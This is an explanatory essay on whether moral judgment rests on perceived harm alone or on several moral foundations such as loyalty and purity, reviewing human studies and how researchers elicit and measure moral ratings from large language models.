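# Do language models judge right and wrong by perceived harm alone?

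## Two theories of moral judgment and how a language model is asked for one

Moral psychologists have long disputed whether people's judgments of right and wrong have a single source. Some hold that a person who calls an act wrong always perceives someone harming someone else. Others hold that people also judge disloyalty, disrespect and defilement to be wrong in their own right, even without a victim. Researchers have recently asked which account better fits the moral judgments of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

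One story shows the difference between the two theories. A car kills a family's dog in front of their house. The family has heard that dog meat is delicious, so they cut up the body, cook it and eat it for dinner. Haidt, Koller and Dias wrote the story for *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993). It describes an act meant to offend people without hurting anyone, and they presented it to 360 adults and children in Brazil and the United States.

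Many people condemn the family. If moral judgment always rests on harm, those people must see a victim. They may think the family will fall ill, or that the dog still has a claim to better treatment. Someone who sees no victim might find the meal disgusting but would not judge it immoral. If purity is a separate concern, a person can agree that the meal hurts nobody and still condemn it because it degrades the people who eat it. Both accounts can therefore predict the same verdict. They differ on whether a person who condemns the meal must see a victim, and a rating of wrongness alone does not show whether the person saw one.

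Haidt and his colleagues asked about perceived harm separately for this reason. Among the adults, 23% thought the family might harm itself, mostly by damaging its health, and another 10% named some other victim. Yet 45% wanted someone to stop or punish the family, so at least 12% wanted intervention without naming a victim.

### Harm as the template, or as one concern among several

The harm account is called the theory of dyadic morality, or dyadic theory. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, traced moral judgment to a mental template with two roles, an agent who acts with intention and a patient who suffers. Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, use that template to define harm as an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient. The more closely an act seems to fit the template, the more immoral it should seem.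 In this theory, moral judgment depends on perceived harm, whatever the facts. Schein and Gray also count norm violation and negative feeling as ingredients of moral judgment, but they hold that harm is what separates a moral wrong from a mere breach of custom. They add that people who have condemned an act tend to infer a victim when none is apparent (dyadic completion), and Gray's wider work holds that people tend to see anyone involved as either an agent or a patient (moral typecasting).

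They reply that researchers, not the people being questioned, decided the dog story was harmless. In their view, people perceive harm quickly and intuitively, and an interview that leaves ample time to reflect will miss some of it. The story is also very strange, which is itself a breach of norms. Gray has not softened the claim since, and Deseret News (2025) summarizes his book *Outraged* as arguing that the perception of harm lies at the core of all moral judgments.

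Moral foundations theory is the main rival. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set it out in 2004 and developed it with Jesse Graham and others. They propose that evolution prepared people everywhere to share several distinct moral concerns, or foundations, which each culture builds up or plays down. The usual five are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (often called sanctity). Some versions add liberty, a concern with coercion and domination. Care and fairness are called "individualizing" because they protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and purity are called "binding" because they hold groups together. American liberals tend to endorse the individualizing foundations more than the binding ones, while conservatives spread their concern more evenly.

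Both camps accept that people moralize chastity, patriotism and obedience. Schein and Gray keep the foundations as a catalogue, comparing them to musical genres, which name kinds of music without explaining how anyone hears it. But they deny that purity or loyalty affects moral judgment independently of harm. In *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), proponents of the harm account repeat their suggestion that they have "disconfirmed moral foundations theory on its own terms". According to a critical reply also published by SPSP, reducing so many moral constructs to one would be an exciting result but may be too good to be true.

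### What a language model computes

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely token. If it always picks the most likely one, the same question gets the same answer every time.

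*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological tests on models, describes the two phases of training. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts text well across an enormous collection of books, articles and web pages. The result is a base model. If someone asks a base model whether eating the dog was wrong, it may continue with an answer, a second question, or whatever else would plausibly follow on a web page. In post-training, the developer uses example answers and human feedback to adjust the model further until it behaves as an assistant. Nearly all the chatbots the public uses are post-trained.

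If a model rates dog-eating as very wrong, the rating might come from patterns in human-written text or from a company's choices in post-training. One way to find out is to compare a base model with its post-trained version, although the base model is harder to question.

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes at each layer between the input text and the output probabilities. With access to an open model's parameters, they can record the activations for stories that contain harm and for similar stories that do not, and look for a concept direction, a line along which the two groups differ. They can then shift the activations along that line and see whether the wrongness rating changes too. This evidence matters because different computations can produce identical ratings. Ye and colleagues cite one experiment in which models expressed values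 through partly distinct internal components, depending on whether the values came from training or from an instruction in the prompt.

None of this requires a model to feel anything about the dog. Ye and colleagues use psychological terms for models only as names for systematic patterns of response. "Perceived harm" in a model is best read the same way, as the amount of harm the model reports when asked, or some measurable counterpart of that in its activations.

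### The vignettes and the questionnaire

Most tests of moral foundations in models use one of two instruments made for people. The Moral Foundations Vignettes, published in 2015, are 132 one-sentence scenarios that all begin "You see". Of these, 116 each depict a violation of one foundation, counting liberty as a foundation, and the other 16 depict odd but innocent behavior, such as drinking a whole cup of coffee with a stirring spoon. People rate each scenario for moral wrongness from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong").

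The psychologists who built the set also asked raters to pick the main reason each act was wrong. They kept a scenario only if at least 60% of raters picked the intended foundation and fewer than 20% picked any other single foundation. A version of the dog story passed easily, with 84% of its raters choosing purity and 3% choosing harm or lack of care. Its average wrongness rating was 3.2. Because raters could pick only one reason, those who chose purity may also have seen harm, so the result is weaker evidence against the harm account than it appears.

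The second instrument, Graham, Haidt and Nosek's *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008), uses abstract items. It has 30 scored items, six for each of the five original foundations. In the first half, people rate from 0 to 5 how relevant certain considerations are to deciding whether something is right or wrong. In the second half, they rate their agreement with general statements on a scale that also runs from 0 to 5. Each foundation's total therefore ranges from 0 to 30. Politically moderate Americans average 20.2 for care and 12.6 for purity. Two further items are used to catch inattentive respondents, including one about whether being good at math is morally relevant. In 2023, Mohammad Atari and his co-authors revised the questionnaire as the MFQ-2, which splits fairness into equality and proportionality.

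| Foundation | Sample vignette (wrongness, 0 to 4) | Sample questionnaire item (relevance or agreement, 0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Care | A teenage boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway | Whether or not someone suffered emotionally |
| Fairness | A student copies a classmate's answers in a make-up exam | Whether or not someone acted unfairly |
| Loyalty | An employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year | Whether or not someone showed a lack of loyalty |
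| Authority | A girl takes the car after curfew, against her father's orders | Respect for authority is something all children need to learn |
| Purity | A man has sex with a frozen chicken, then cooks it for dinner | People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed |
| Liberty | A man tells his fiancée that she must switch to his political party | None in the 2008 version |

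The two instruments can give different results for the same person. The questionnaire records what people believe about their own morality, and someone who rates purity low in the abstract may still recoil from the chicken. To answer the purity item in the table, people must also suppose that a disgusting act harms no one, and a dyadic theorist doubts they can do this. Agreement with the item is therefore stronger evidence that people endorse the idea of a harmless wrong than that they perceive no harm when they judge a real case.

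### From a question to a number

Researchers can get a rating from a model by giving it a prompt with a fixed scale. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave the vignettes to 21 models from six companies, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. His prompt asks how wrong the behavior is, lists five labeled options from 0 to 4, and tells the model to respond with only the number of one option, leaving any explanation for the next line. He sent each vignette in a separate request so that one answer could not affect the next.

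A single reply is a poor measurement, because the software may have picked an unlikely token. Kirgis dealt with this in two ways. For most models he sent each question ten times and averaged the replies. For the xAI models, and for those OpenAI models that do not reason at length before they answer, he could obtain the token probabilities themselves. There he took the three likeliest answers, multiplied each rating by its probability and added up the results:

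E = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + s₃p₃

Here s is a rating and p is the probability the model assigns to it. Suppose a model assigns 0.60 to "3", 0.25 to "4" and 0.10 to "2", with the other 0.05 spread over other tokens. The sum is (3 × 0.60) + (4 × 0.25) + (2 × 0.10) = 3.00. But those three answers cover only 0.95 of the probability, and the formula as Kirgis prints it doesn't correct for the rest. Dividing by 0.95 gives 3.16, the proper average of the three. Averaging ten repeated queries to the same model would also tend to give a figure near 3.16, but any one batch of ten would typically be off by about 0.2.

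These discrepancies are small, and the first nearly vanishes when the top three answers have almost all the probability, as they often will when the prompt allows only five. But in the original human sample, the average wrongness of the foundations ranged only from 2.0 for loyalty to 2.8 for purity, so a shift of 0.16 is a fifth of the whole range. The weighted average also reflects the model's uncertainty. If a researcher kept only the most likely answer, a model that puts 0.60 on "3" would look identical to one that puts 0.99 on it.

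Either method can mislead if the question is badly posed. Ye and colleagues report that changing the order of the options or the wording of a prompt can shift a model's answers systematically, and that next-token probabilities do not always match the choice a model states when asked directly. The vignettes and the questionnaire have also been public for years, so they may have been in a model's training data, and its answers may partly reproduce what people have written about them.

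### Why it matters for advice

People already use models as advisors, as Kirgis notes, and some of their questions are moral. The advice they get could depend on how the model judges. In another of the 1993 stories, a dying woman asks her son to promise that he will visit her grave every week. He promises, but after her death he is too busy to go. If the son asked a chatbot whether he had done wrong, a model that considered only harm to the living would find little beyond his own guilt and would probably tell him to forgive himself. A model that also gave weight to loyalty or respect for parents might tell him to visit the grave.

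Which advice sounds right depends on who is asking. Haidt and colleagues asked whether such a custom could be acceptable in another country. Among adults at a night school in Recife, in Brazil's poor northeast, 87% condemned the broken promise even as a foreign custom, compared with 20% of students at the University of Pennsylvania. Even within Philadelphia, 80% of the adults interviewed in a poor part of the city wanted the family in the dog story stopped or punished, compared with 10% of the students. Each group had only 30 people, so the percentages are rough, but gaps this wide are unlikely to be due to chance.

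A dyadic theorist can explain such gaps by saying that the communities see different victims, and a few adults did name the mother's spirit. But across all five offensive stories, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they named a victim, though they differed a great deal in how much they condemned. This favors the idea of separate concerns, if people's spoken answers about harm can be trusted. If a model gives advice that suits only the students, the harm account implies that its developer should give it a wider sense of who or what can suffer. On the foundations account, the model would also have to give loyalty and purity some weight in cases where it finds no victim.

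## What the harm theory claims about agents, patients and victims

Dyadic theory begins with how people see other minds. *Moral Typecasting* (Gray and Wegner, 2009) describes a 2007 survey in which people compared thirteen characters, two at a time, on eighteen mental capacities such as feeling hunger or exercising self-control. The characters included a baby, a frog, a dead woman, a robot, God and the respondents themselves. The answers fell along two dimensions, experience (the capacity to feel things like pain, fear and pleasure) and agency (the capacity to plan and act). People rated normal adults high on both. They saw babies and animals as having experience but little agency, and God and the robot as having agency but little experience.

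Agency and experience were each linked to a different moral attitude. When people chose which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death, they tended to pick the one with more agency. When they chose which one it would pain them more to harm, they tended to pick the one with more experience. Gray and colleagues base the two roles in their template, agent and patient, on these dimensions. In this template, a puppy is only a patient, because people want to protect it but don't accuse it of injustice.

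The theory's proponents compare the template to most people's mental picture of a dog. No definition covers every dog, because some have no fur and some don't bark, yet people can tell how close an animal comes to the typical case. In one of the proponents' studies, about 100 people each named a morally wrong act. Just over half (51%) named killing, rape or some other deliberate injury, and another 19% named stealing. Harm is clearly the typical wrong, but this supports the theory less than it may seem to, because other members of a category need not share what makes one example typical. Most people asked to name a vehicle would probably say a car, but they don't think of a boat as a kind of car.

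### What makes an act immoral and not just odd or unpleasant

Schein and Gray compare their three ingredients of condemnation (a norm violation, a negative feeling and perceived harm) to the heat, oxygen and fuel that a fire needs. Giving a stranger a million dollars breaks everyone's expectations, but nobody feels bad about it. An adult who spits in his own soup and then eats it breaks a norm and disgusts the other diners, but most people would still hesitate to call him immoral. They wouldn't hesitate if he spat in someone else's soup, because then there would be a victim.

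Harm, broken norms and negative feelings overlap, since a deliberate injury usually breaks a norm and upsets people as well. Schein and Gray also accept that disgust or a strong local norm can make people condemn an act more once they treat it as a moral matter, and that disgust can affect judgments even after researchers control for harm. The theory is therefore less extreme than the phrase "harm alone" suggests. Its proponents have to predict that an act which seems to harm nobody will rarely seem immoral at all, but they can accept that wrongness and harm don't always match exactly.

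Harm, as Schein and Gray define it, requires intention, so a rockslide that breaks a hiker's leg does damage but not harm. Intention, vulnerability and causation are also matters of perception. Schein and Gray give the example of two turkey farmers. One keeps his birds in tiny cages with their beaks seared off and sees no harm in it, while the other sees a rich mental life in his turkeys and hates the idea of hurting them.

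Perceived harm also comes in degrees. When Schein and Gray timed people classifying acts as harmful, murder and rape took about 600 milliseconds, adultery about 700, lying about 800 and gossip about 850. This order roughly matched how immoral the acts seemed, from most to least. People can also respond to harm that might have happened. They condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely because they can easily imagine the crash. On this view, researchers should ask how harmful an act seems rather than whether it is harmful or harmless.

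### From harm to wrongness, and back again

Schein and Gray use the term "dyadic comparison" for matching an act against the template, and they think it starts when someone notices a broken norm. To test this without the associations that real crimes carry, Hester, Payne and Gray used invented verbs, as in "John gished Mary". They varied whether the sentence mentioned Mary, whether John acted intentionally or by accident, and whether Mary cried or laughed. People condemned John more when the sentence included a second person, when he acted intentionally, or when Mary suffered, even though "gish" means nothing and they had to answer under time pressure.

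This is good evidence that the template can cause condemnation, since the researchers changed the harm themselves and the judgments changed with it. It doesn't show that condemnation always needs the template, because the participants had no other information to judge by, and a sentence that hinted at betrayal or defilement might also have led them to condemn.

Dyadic completion works in the opposite direction. A person who has already condemned an act, or who sees someone suffering, fills in whatever part of the template is missing, much as people see a whole triangle in a drawing that shows only its corners. Sometimes the missing part is the victim, and the experiments on supposedly harmless acts depend on people filling it in. Sometimes it is the culprit, as in a medieval case Gray and colleagues mention, in which villagers found a pig beside a dead child and a court tried, convicted and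 hanged the pig. The missing part can also be the cause. In a 1992 study by Mark Alicke, people held a speeding driver more responsible for a crash if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he had an innocent reason to hurry.

Together the two processes form what Schein and Gray call the dyadic loop. An act that seems a little harmful seems a little wrong, which makes it seem more harmful, and so on. They suggest that smoking came to seem more harmful and more wrong in this way once people began to worry about children breathing the smoke. They also cite experiments by Joshua Rottman and colleagues in which seven-year-olds heard about arbitrary acts, such as people covering their heads with sticks. Children who heard that an act was harmful judged it wrong, even three months later, and those who heard only that it was "just wrong" came to connect it with harm.

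The loop makes the theory harder to test. If ratings of harm and wrongness rise together, perceived harm may have caused the condemnation or the reverse, and dyadic theorists expect both. The same problem arises when a researcher asks a language model for the two ratings. To learn which comes first, the researcher has to change one and see whether the other changes.

### Typecasting people as agents or patients

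Theft normally requires two people, a thief and a victim, because taking money from your own wallet isn't theft. Gray and Wegner proposed that observers extend this division from acts to people. Someone they have come to see as an agent, whether good or evil, should seem less capable of suffering, and someone they see as a patient should seem less responsible.

In one of their experiments, 50 people read about Michael and Jeffrey, who worked for an environmentally friendly company. A new chief executive planned to scrap the green policies to raise profits. Jeffrey walked out of the meeting in protest, and Michael followed him. Later, at a restaurant, someone spilled scalding coffee on both men. Participants rated which of the two felt more pain, on a scale from 1 ("Definitely Michael") to 7 ("Definitely Jeffrey"), with 4 for "Can't decide". If leading the protest had no effect on these ratings,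 the average should have been about 4. It was 3.16, with a standard deviation of 1.40, so participants leaned towards Michael, the follower. If there were no real effect, a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

Another version made Jeffrey the leader of a scheme to bring in polluting policies. People again thought Michael felt the coffee more, though the effect was smaller (3.64). Gray and Wegner also reversed the experiment. They described Michael as genetically more sensitive to pain and then had the two men steal a car together. People held Jeffrey slightly more responsible (an average of 4.41).

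These are modest shifts on single questions. Xiao, in a poster proposing a replication, calls the original studies underpowered and objects to their reliance on one rating item. FORRT's *Moral typecasting*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful repeat. In 2018 the Many Labs 2 project confirmed that people hold an adult more responsible for harming a baby than a baby for harming an adult, with an effect of 0.95 standard deviations, slightly larger than the original 0.80. But nearly any theory of responsibility would predict that result, so it is a much easier test than the spilled coffee.

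*Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* also reports some evidence against typecasting. In its six studies, people attributed less agency to those who did harm, whereas typecasting implies they would attribute more. Part of the conflict may come from different meanings of "agency". People can think a man who beats his dog is entirely to blame and also lacks self-control, so a researcher who measures blame will get a different answer from one who measures self-control. Either way, typecasting looks like the least secure part of the theory. The rest could be true without it, because people could still judge acts by comparing them with a template even if they easily perceived a villain's suffering.

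### Writing the theory as an equation

Gray and his co-authors set out the theory in words and diagrams. Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, turned it into algebra so that software could compute with it. Varshney, a researcher at IBM, neither defends the theory against its rivals nor offers evidence for it. The paper is still useful here because it forces some choices that the prose leaves open. Its main formula is

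W = k(A × P × H)^α

W is how wrong the act seems, A is how intentional the agent seems, P is how vulnerable the patient seems, and H is how clearly the act seems to cause harm. The weight k depends on the kind of act, and the exponent α represents how sensitive a culture is to wrongdoing. People who disagree about an act use the same formula with different inputs.

This example uses the family who cooked their dog, with k and α set to 1. The numbers below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents are the parents, who meant to serve the meat but did not mean to hurt anyone. The possible patients are their children.

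| What the observer thinks | A | P | H | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meat might make the children ill | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Nobody involved can suffer from this | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A child did fall ill, so the parents must have known the risk | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| The mother is sick with grief and hardly knew what she was doing | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.12 |

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, a zero for any of them makes the wrongness zero. The observer in the second row therefore cannot judge the meal wrong, however disgusting it seems. Varshney suggests that the weight k might exceed 1 for acts that break a sacred taboo, but doubling it would raise the first row to 0.40 and leave the second at zero. The formula thus rules out harmless wrongs. But letting k vary with the kind of act is a partial concession to moral foundations theory, because two acts with identical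 perceived harm could then differ in wrongness if one of them breaks a taboo. If judgments reduced completely to harm, k would have to be the same for every kind of violation.

Varshney describes an exponent above 1 as vigilance, where even minor events cause outrage, and an exponent below 1 as numbness. But with ratings between 0 and 1, an exponent above 1 lowers the result and an exponent below 1 raises it. For example, squaring 0.20 gives 0.04, while its square root is about 0.45. His description only works on a scale where the product of the three ratings is greater than 1.

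Varshney starts from a structural causal model, a standard tool in which each quantity depends only on those that come before it. Vulnerability and the harmful act determine suffering, which together with intention determines wrongness. In such a model, a researcher can set one input without changing the others, which isn't possible in human judgment as dyadic theorists describe it.

The third row of the table shows one reason. After learning about an outcome, the observer raised its estimate of how much the parents had intended it. Psychologists call this the Knobe effect. In experiments on the effect, an executive says he cares only about profit. People say he harmed the environment intentionally if his program damages it, but they don't say he helped it intentionally if the program benefits it.

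The problem in the fourth row comes from typecasting, because the mother's suffering makes her seem less of an agent. Varshney writes this as A being proportional to 1/P. If A and P meant the same things there as in the main formula, they would cancel out, and wrongness would depend on H alone. The rule makes sense only if it links two ratings of the same person, such as the mother's agency and her capacity to suffer. Gray and Wegner predicted the opposite effect between the two members of a pair, that a blameworthy agent makes the other person look more like a victim.

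Completion raises a deeper problem. Suppose the observer in the second row feels that the meal is wrong anyway, looks for a victim and thinks of the children. P then rises from 0 to 0.8 because of a feeling of wrongness, which was supposed to be the formula's output. Varshney avoids this by having observers supply the victim first and condemn the act afterwards. In Schein and Gray's account, condemnation comes first, at least in part. But under the formula, an observer who sees no victim has no condemnation to start from, so something else must start the process. Schein and Gray suggest it may be rote learning or a faint resemblance to the template, while a moral foundations theorist would say it was purity.

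Varshney proposes that language models could supply the three ratings for any story, and ordinary software could multiply them. The model's ratings would also be perceptions, and they would reflect the views of whichever people the model had learned from.

### Why people with the same template disagree

If everyone judges by the same template, political disagreement must come from what people put into it. Schein and Gray give the example of abortion, where both sides accept that killing bacteria is permissible and killing babies is not, but disagree about which a ten-week-old fetus more resembles. In one of their studies, people chose the worse of two acts, such as burning the national flag in private or signing a secret pledge to hire only people of one's own race. Conservatives condemned the disloyal acts more and also saw more harm in them.

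Gray's recent work focuses mostly on vulnerability. In a podcast summary, Templeton World Charity Foundation's *What Polarization Teaches us About Harm and Human Understanding*, he says that everyone condemns abusing a child, and that "the disagreement starts when we ask: Who else is vulnerable?" Gray and Pratt (2025), in *Morality in our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, extend the argument to differences between cultures. They argue that everyone perceives harm by combining intention, causation and suffering, but that culture affects what counts as each. For example, a community that believes in souls recognizes more potential victims than one that does not.

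In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (2026), Womick, Kubin and colleagues reported twelve studies of "assumptions of vulnerability", people's beliefs about who is especially open to harm and mistreatment. They sorted the possible victims into four clusters: the environment, the "othered", the powerful and the divine. Liberals tended to divide the world into vulnerable groups and invulnerable oppressors, while conservatives saw vulnerability as more evenly spread among individuals. These assumptions predicted moral judgments and charitable behavior. They also explained the link between ideology and moral judgment, usually better than moral foundations did. In University at Buffalo's *Liberals and conservatives see different victims* (2026), co-author Daniela Goya-Tocchetto concludes that people who want to reduce political conflict may do better to talk about who is vulnerable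 than to try to change anyone's values.

The most useful result is that when Womick and colleagues experimentally changed people's assumptions about vulnerability, those people's moral evaluations changed as well. Without this result, a critic could say that conservatives see the flag as vulnerable only because they already disapprove of burning it. The experiments show that assumptions about vulnerability are a cause of moral judgment, but leave open whether they are the only one, and "usually better" means that foundations sometimes did as well or better. The 1993 interviews about the dog and the broken promise also fit this account poorly, because the groups differed far more in how much they condemned than in how often they named a victim.

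### Whether the theory could turn out to be wrong

A skeptic may suspect that no result could count against dyadic theory. Its proponents define harm by perception and count almost anything as a patient, including souls, animals, future generations and the social order. According to Exploring the Problem Space, a blog that quotes Gray and Pratt's review, conservatives are more likely to see things such as the American flag as vulnerable. If someone who condemns flag-burning names a victim, the theory seems confirmed, but if she names none, its defenders can still say that she perceived harm intuitively and then reasoned it away. Schein and Gray even allow an abstract value such as purity to be a vulnerable entity in its own right. On that reading, every breach of purity harms purity, so the theory would be true by definition.

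Schein and Gray reply that researchers can measure perceived harm. They can ask the people making the judgments how harmful an act seems and who suffers, preferably under time pressure, and compare the answers with separate ratings of wrongness, disgust and weirdness. In one study of attitudes to genetically modified food, perceived harm explained thirty times as much of the variation in condemnation as disgust did. Disgust could have explained more, and researchers who attribute opposition to such food to concerns about purity had reason to expect that it would. Schein and Gray acknowledge that the data were correlational and self-reported.

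They also say the theory would be false if, once researchers had controlled for norms and feelings, intuitive perceptions of harm had no causal link to intuitive judgments of immorality. This is a real test but a very easy one to pass, because moral foundations theorists count care among the foundations and also expect harm to cause condemnation. The two sides disagree about whether anything else causes it independently, and the theory could pass this test and still be wrong about that.

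How the theory's defenders respond to unwelcome findings is perhaps a better guide. In 2015, Emma Buchtel and colleagues found that Chinese participants rated refusing an elderly person a bus seat as more immoral than murdering that person. Schein and Gray answered that the study may have measured politeness, and that norms matter in their theory too. They may well be right about the wording, but they declined to take participants at their word about immorality, although they insist elsewhere that researchers should do so about harm.

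Schein and Gray handled another case better. In a large survey, the Yasawans of Fiji gave little weight to intention, which the theory treats as part of harm. Schein and Gray attribute this to a local norm against discussing what goes on in other people's minds. If they are right, Yasawans should pay more attention to intention when someone directs them to it. When Rita McNamara had Yasawan adults focus on the thoughts behind actions, they did distinguish more sharply between failed attempts and accidents.

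The claim has also become stronger. In 2018 Schein and Gray wrote that harmless wrongs were logically possible but should be psychologically rare, and they described the relation as statistical, with possible exceptions. The blog quotes the 2025 review as stating that "harmless wrongs do not exist". The older version allows for a few people who condemn an act and sincerely see no victim. Such people would refute the newer version, unless its defenders appealed to harm that nobody can report. To keep the claim testable, researchers have to ask whether anyone capable of suffering is worse off because of the act. Asked only about harm, a person or a language model could answer "yes, it harms the flag" without indicating whether there is a victim.

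## What it means for purity, loyalty and authority to be separate concerns

According to moral foundations theory, someone who condemns flag-burning but names no victim does so because she values loyalty to her country and sees burning its flag as disloyal. On this account, she may also think it hurts veterans, but she would condemn it even if she didn't. This explains her judgment only if loyalty is more than a name for the acts she condemns. The theory's supporters have made both strong and weak claims about what else it might be.

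The strong claim is that evolution gave people several distinct mental mechanisms, each of which responds to its own kind of event with its own kind of emotion, much as different taste buds respond to sweet and sour. On this view, the purity mechanism first kept our ancestors away from spoiled food and corpses, and later also came to respond to sacrilege and forbidden sex. If so, disgust should play a special part in judgments of purity, and people should process impure acts differently from harmful ones.

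The weak claim is that people have several moral concerns that researchers can tell apart and have good reason to measure separately, just as doctors record both height and weight even though the two tend to go together. Dyadic theorists can accept most of this, since they already use the foundations as a catalogue of moral concerns.

A third possibility, between the two claims, is that people inherit no mechanism for condemning disloyalty but learn from their parents to condemn it even when they see no harm. This possibility matters most for language models, which did not evolve but could have learned from human writing to treat disloyalty as wrong in itself.

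*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) restates the theory's five criteria for a foundation. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, which describes the societies psychologists have mostly studied.) People should apply the concern when they judge others, react to breaches automatically and with feeling, and do so in a wide range of cultures. There should also be evidence that the concern is innate and a good account of how it evolved. These criteria fit the strong claim, but the theory has never depended on a fixed number of foundations. Jesse Graham and his co-authors wrote in 2013 that they did not know the true number, which might be five or over a hundred, and insisted only that morality has more than one foundation.

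### Definitions and test cases

The table paraphrases Atari and colleagues' definitions of the three binding foundations. In each easy case, a foundation seems to explain the condemnation better than harm does.

| Foundation | Intuitions about | Easy case | Case that harm also explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Cooperating with one's own group and competing with other groups | A woman cheers for the visiting team when her own country plays at home | A soldier sells his unit's position to the enemy |
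| Authority | Deferring to legitimate authorities and defending traditions, which people see as sources of stability | A man stays seated when the judge enters the courtroom | A sailor ignores the captain's orders in a storm |
| Purity | Avoiding contamination and degradation of the body or spirit | A man who lives alone pours urine over himself | A son eats chicken soon after his father's death |

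The chicken example comes from the anthropologist Richard Shweder's interviews in India and Chicago, which later inspired moral foundations theory. His Brahmin interviewees condemned the meal and talked about polluting the soul and defiling the body. They also believed it could stop the father's soul from reaching the afterlife, which would make the father a victim. An American who didn't know this belief might see the meal as a harmless breach of purity.

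The easy cases for loyalty and authority are also rather trivial. Many people would call the woman disloyal and the man rude without calling either immoral, as a dyadic theorist would expect once the harm is removed. People are more likely to condemn pouring urine over oneself as immoral, which may be why the two camps have argued mostly about purity.

Atari and colleagues limit care to "emotional and physical damage to another individual", but perceived harm in dyadic theory can also include damage to oneself, a soul or a nation. An experiment that separates purity from care therefore doesn't show that purity is separate from perceived harm. Authority also overlaps with perceived harm, because someone who defers to leaders for fear of chaos may be thinking of the people chaos would hurt.

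### The political finding behind the two groups

Researchers call loyalty, authority and purity "binding" partly because Americans who endorse one tend to endorse the others. Atari and colleagues analyzed 262,629 American responses to the original questionnaire and found two almost separate clusters, with care and fairness in one and the binding foundations in the other. But when they gave the MFQ-2 to about 205 people in each of 19 other nations, all the foundations formed a single cluster in 16 of those nations. Ireland and New Zealand had a split similar to the American one, while in Peru purity went with equality. So the grouping seems to describe the United States and a few other countries better than people in general.

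The political difference between liberals and conservatives is more widespread. According to UK Values' *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, progressives prioritize equality even more than care. With the other foundations held constant, each extra point on the five-point authority scale in the 19-nation data was associated with a position 0.55 points further right on a ten-point political scale. An extra point on equality was associated with a position 0.57 points further left. An extra point on purity was associated with a position only 0.13 points further right, so much of purity's usual link with conservatism seems to overlap with the other foundations.

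### Harming others and defiling oneself

If purity and harm are separate concerns, some features of an act should affect them differently. One such feature may be whether people act on themselves or on someone else. In *Harming Ourselves and Defiling Others*, Chakroff, Dungan and Young (2013) analyzed answers from 331 Americans, who each read four short scenarios. In one, Steven punches someone in the ribs. Each act was harmful or impure, targeted the actor or another person, and was intentional or accidental. Participants rated the acts on seven-point scales. The researchers averaged ratings of damage and anger to measure perceived harm, and ratings of disgust and unnaturalness to measure perceived impurity.

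People rated the impure acts as more impure (5.1) than harmful (4.3), so they could tell impurity from harm. But they saw about as much harm in the impure acts as in the harmful ones (4.4), as a dyadic theorist would expect. They also rated acts on oneself as more impure (4.4) than harmful (3.9), but acts on others as almost equally impure (4.9) and harmful (4.8).

Ratings of harm and impurity correlated at 0.76. After removing this overlap, Chakroff and colleagues report that people saw harming oneself as more impure than harmful, and defiling someone else as more harmful than impure. Those two labels were probably swapped by mistake, because the group sizes add up to the paper's own totals only if they are switched. With the labels switched, both results reverse. The target of an act had some influence on how people classified it, but the act itself mattered much more.

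In the same experiment, more conservative participants judged the acts more harshly overall, especially acts people did to themselves. But conservatism predicted harsh judgments of harmful acts about as well as harsh judgments of impure ones, which fits poorly with the usual view that conservatives are especially concerned with purity.

Dungan, Chakroff and Young later asked directly about wrongness in *The relevance of moral norms in distinct relational contexts* (2017). They asked 526 Americans to imagine standing with a friend in front of two buckets, one of painfully hot water that would not burn and the other of a stranger's sterile urine. Each person had to put a hand in one bucket, and the participant decided who got which. Participants rated choosing the urine for themselves as more wrong (4.37 out of 7) than choosing the hot water (3.31). They rated choosing the hot water for the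 friend as slightly more wrong than choosing the urine, but this difference could easily have been due to chance.

Harm could explain this result, because anyone who takes the urine leaves the hot water for the friend. Dungan and colleagues therefore designed a second study in which the choices were independent. In it, 128 people rated ten injuries, such as a pinprick or a broken leg, and ten impure acts, such as cooking and eating a pet dog. Half imagined choosing these things for themselves and half for a friend.

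| Wrongness, on a 100-point scale | For oneself | For a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | 29.8 | 53.1 |
| Impure acts | 48.7 | 48.3 |

To participants, the injuries seemed much worse when done to a friend than to themselves, but the impure acts seemed equally wrong either way. Participants also rated the impure acts about half as harmful as the injuries (27.8 against 54.4), whoever the target was. Yet when they imagined doing these things to themselves, they judged the impure acts considerably more wrong than the injuries. If wrongness simply followed perceived harm, they should have judged the injuries more wrong.

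A regression on the same ratings gave similar results. For acts on a friend, each extra point of perceived harm went with 0.61 more points of wrongness, and each extra point of grossness with 0.30. For acts on oneself, the figures were about 0.28 for harm and 0.61 for grossness. In a third study, Dungan and colleagues varied both the perpetrator and the victim. Perceived harm consistently predicted wrongness, while perceived impurity again mattered more for acts on oneself.

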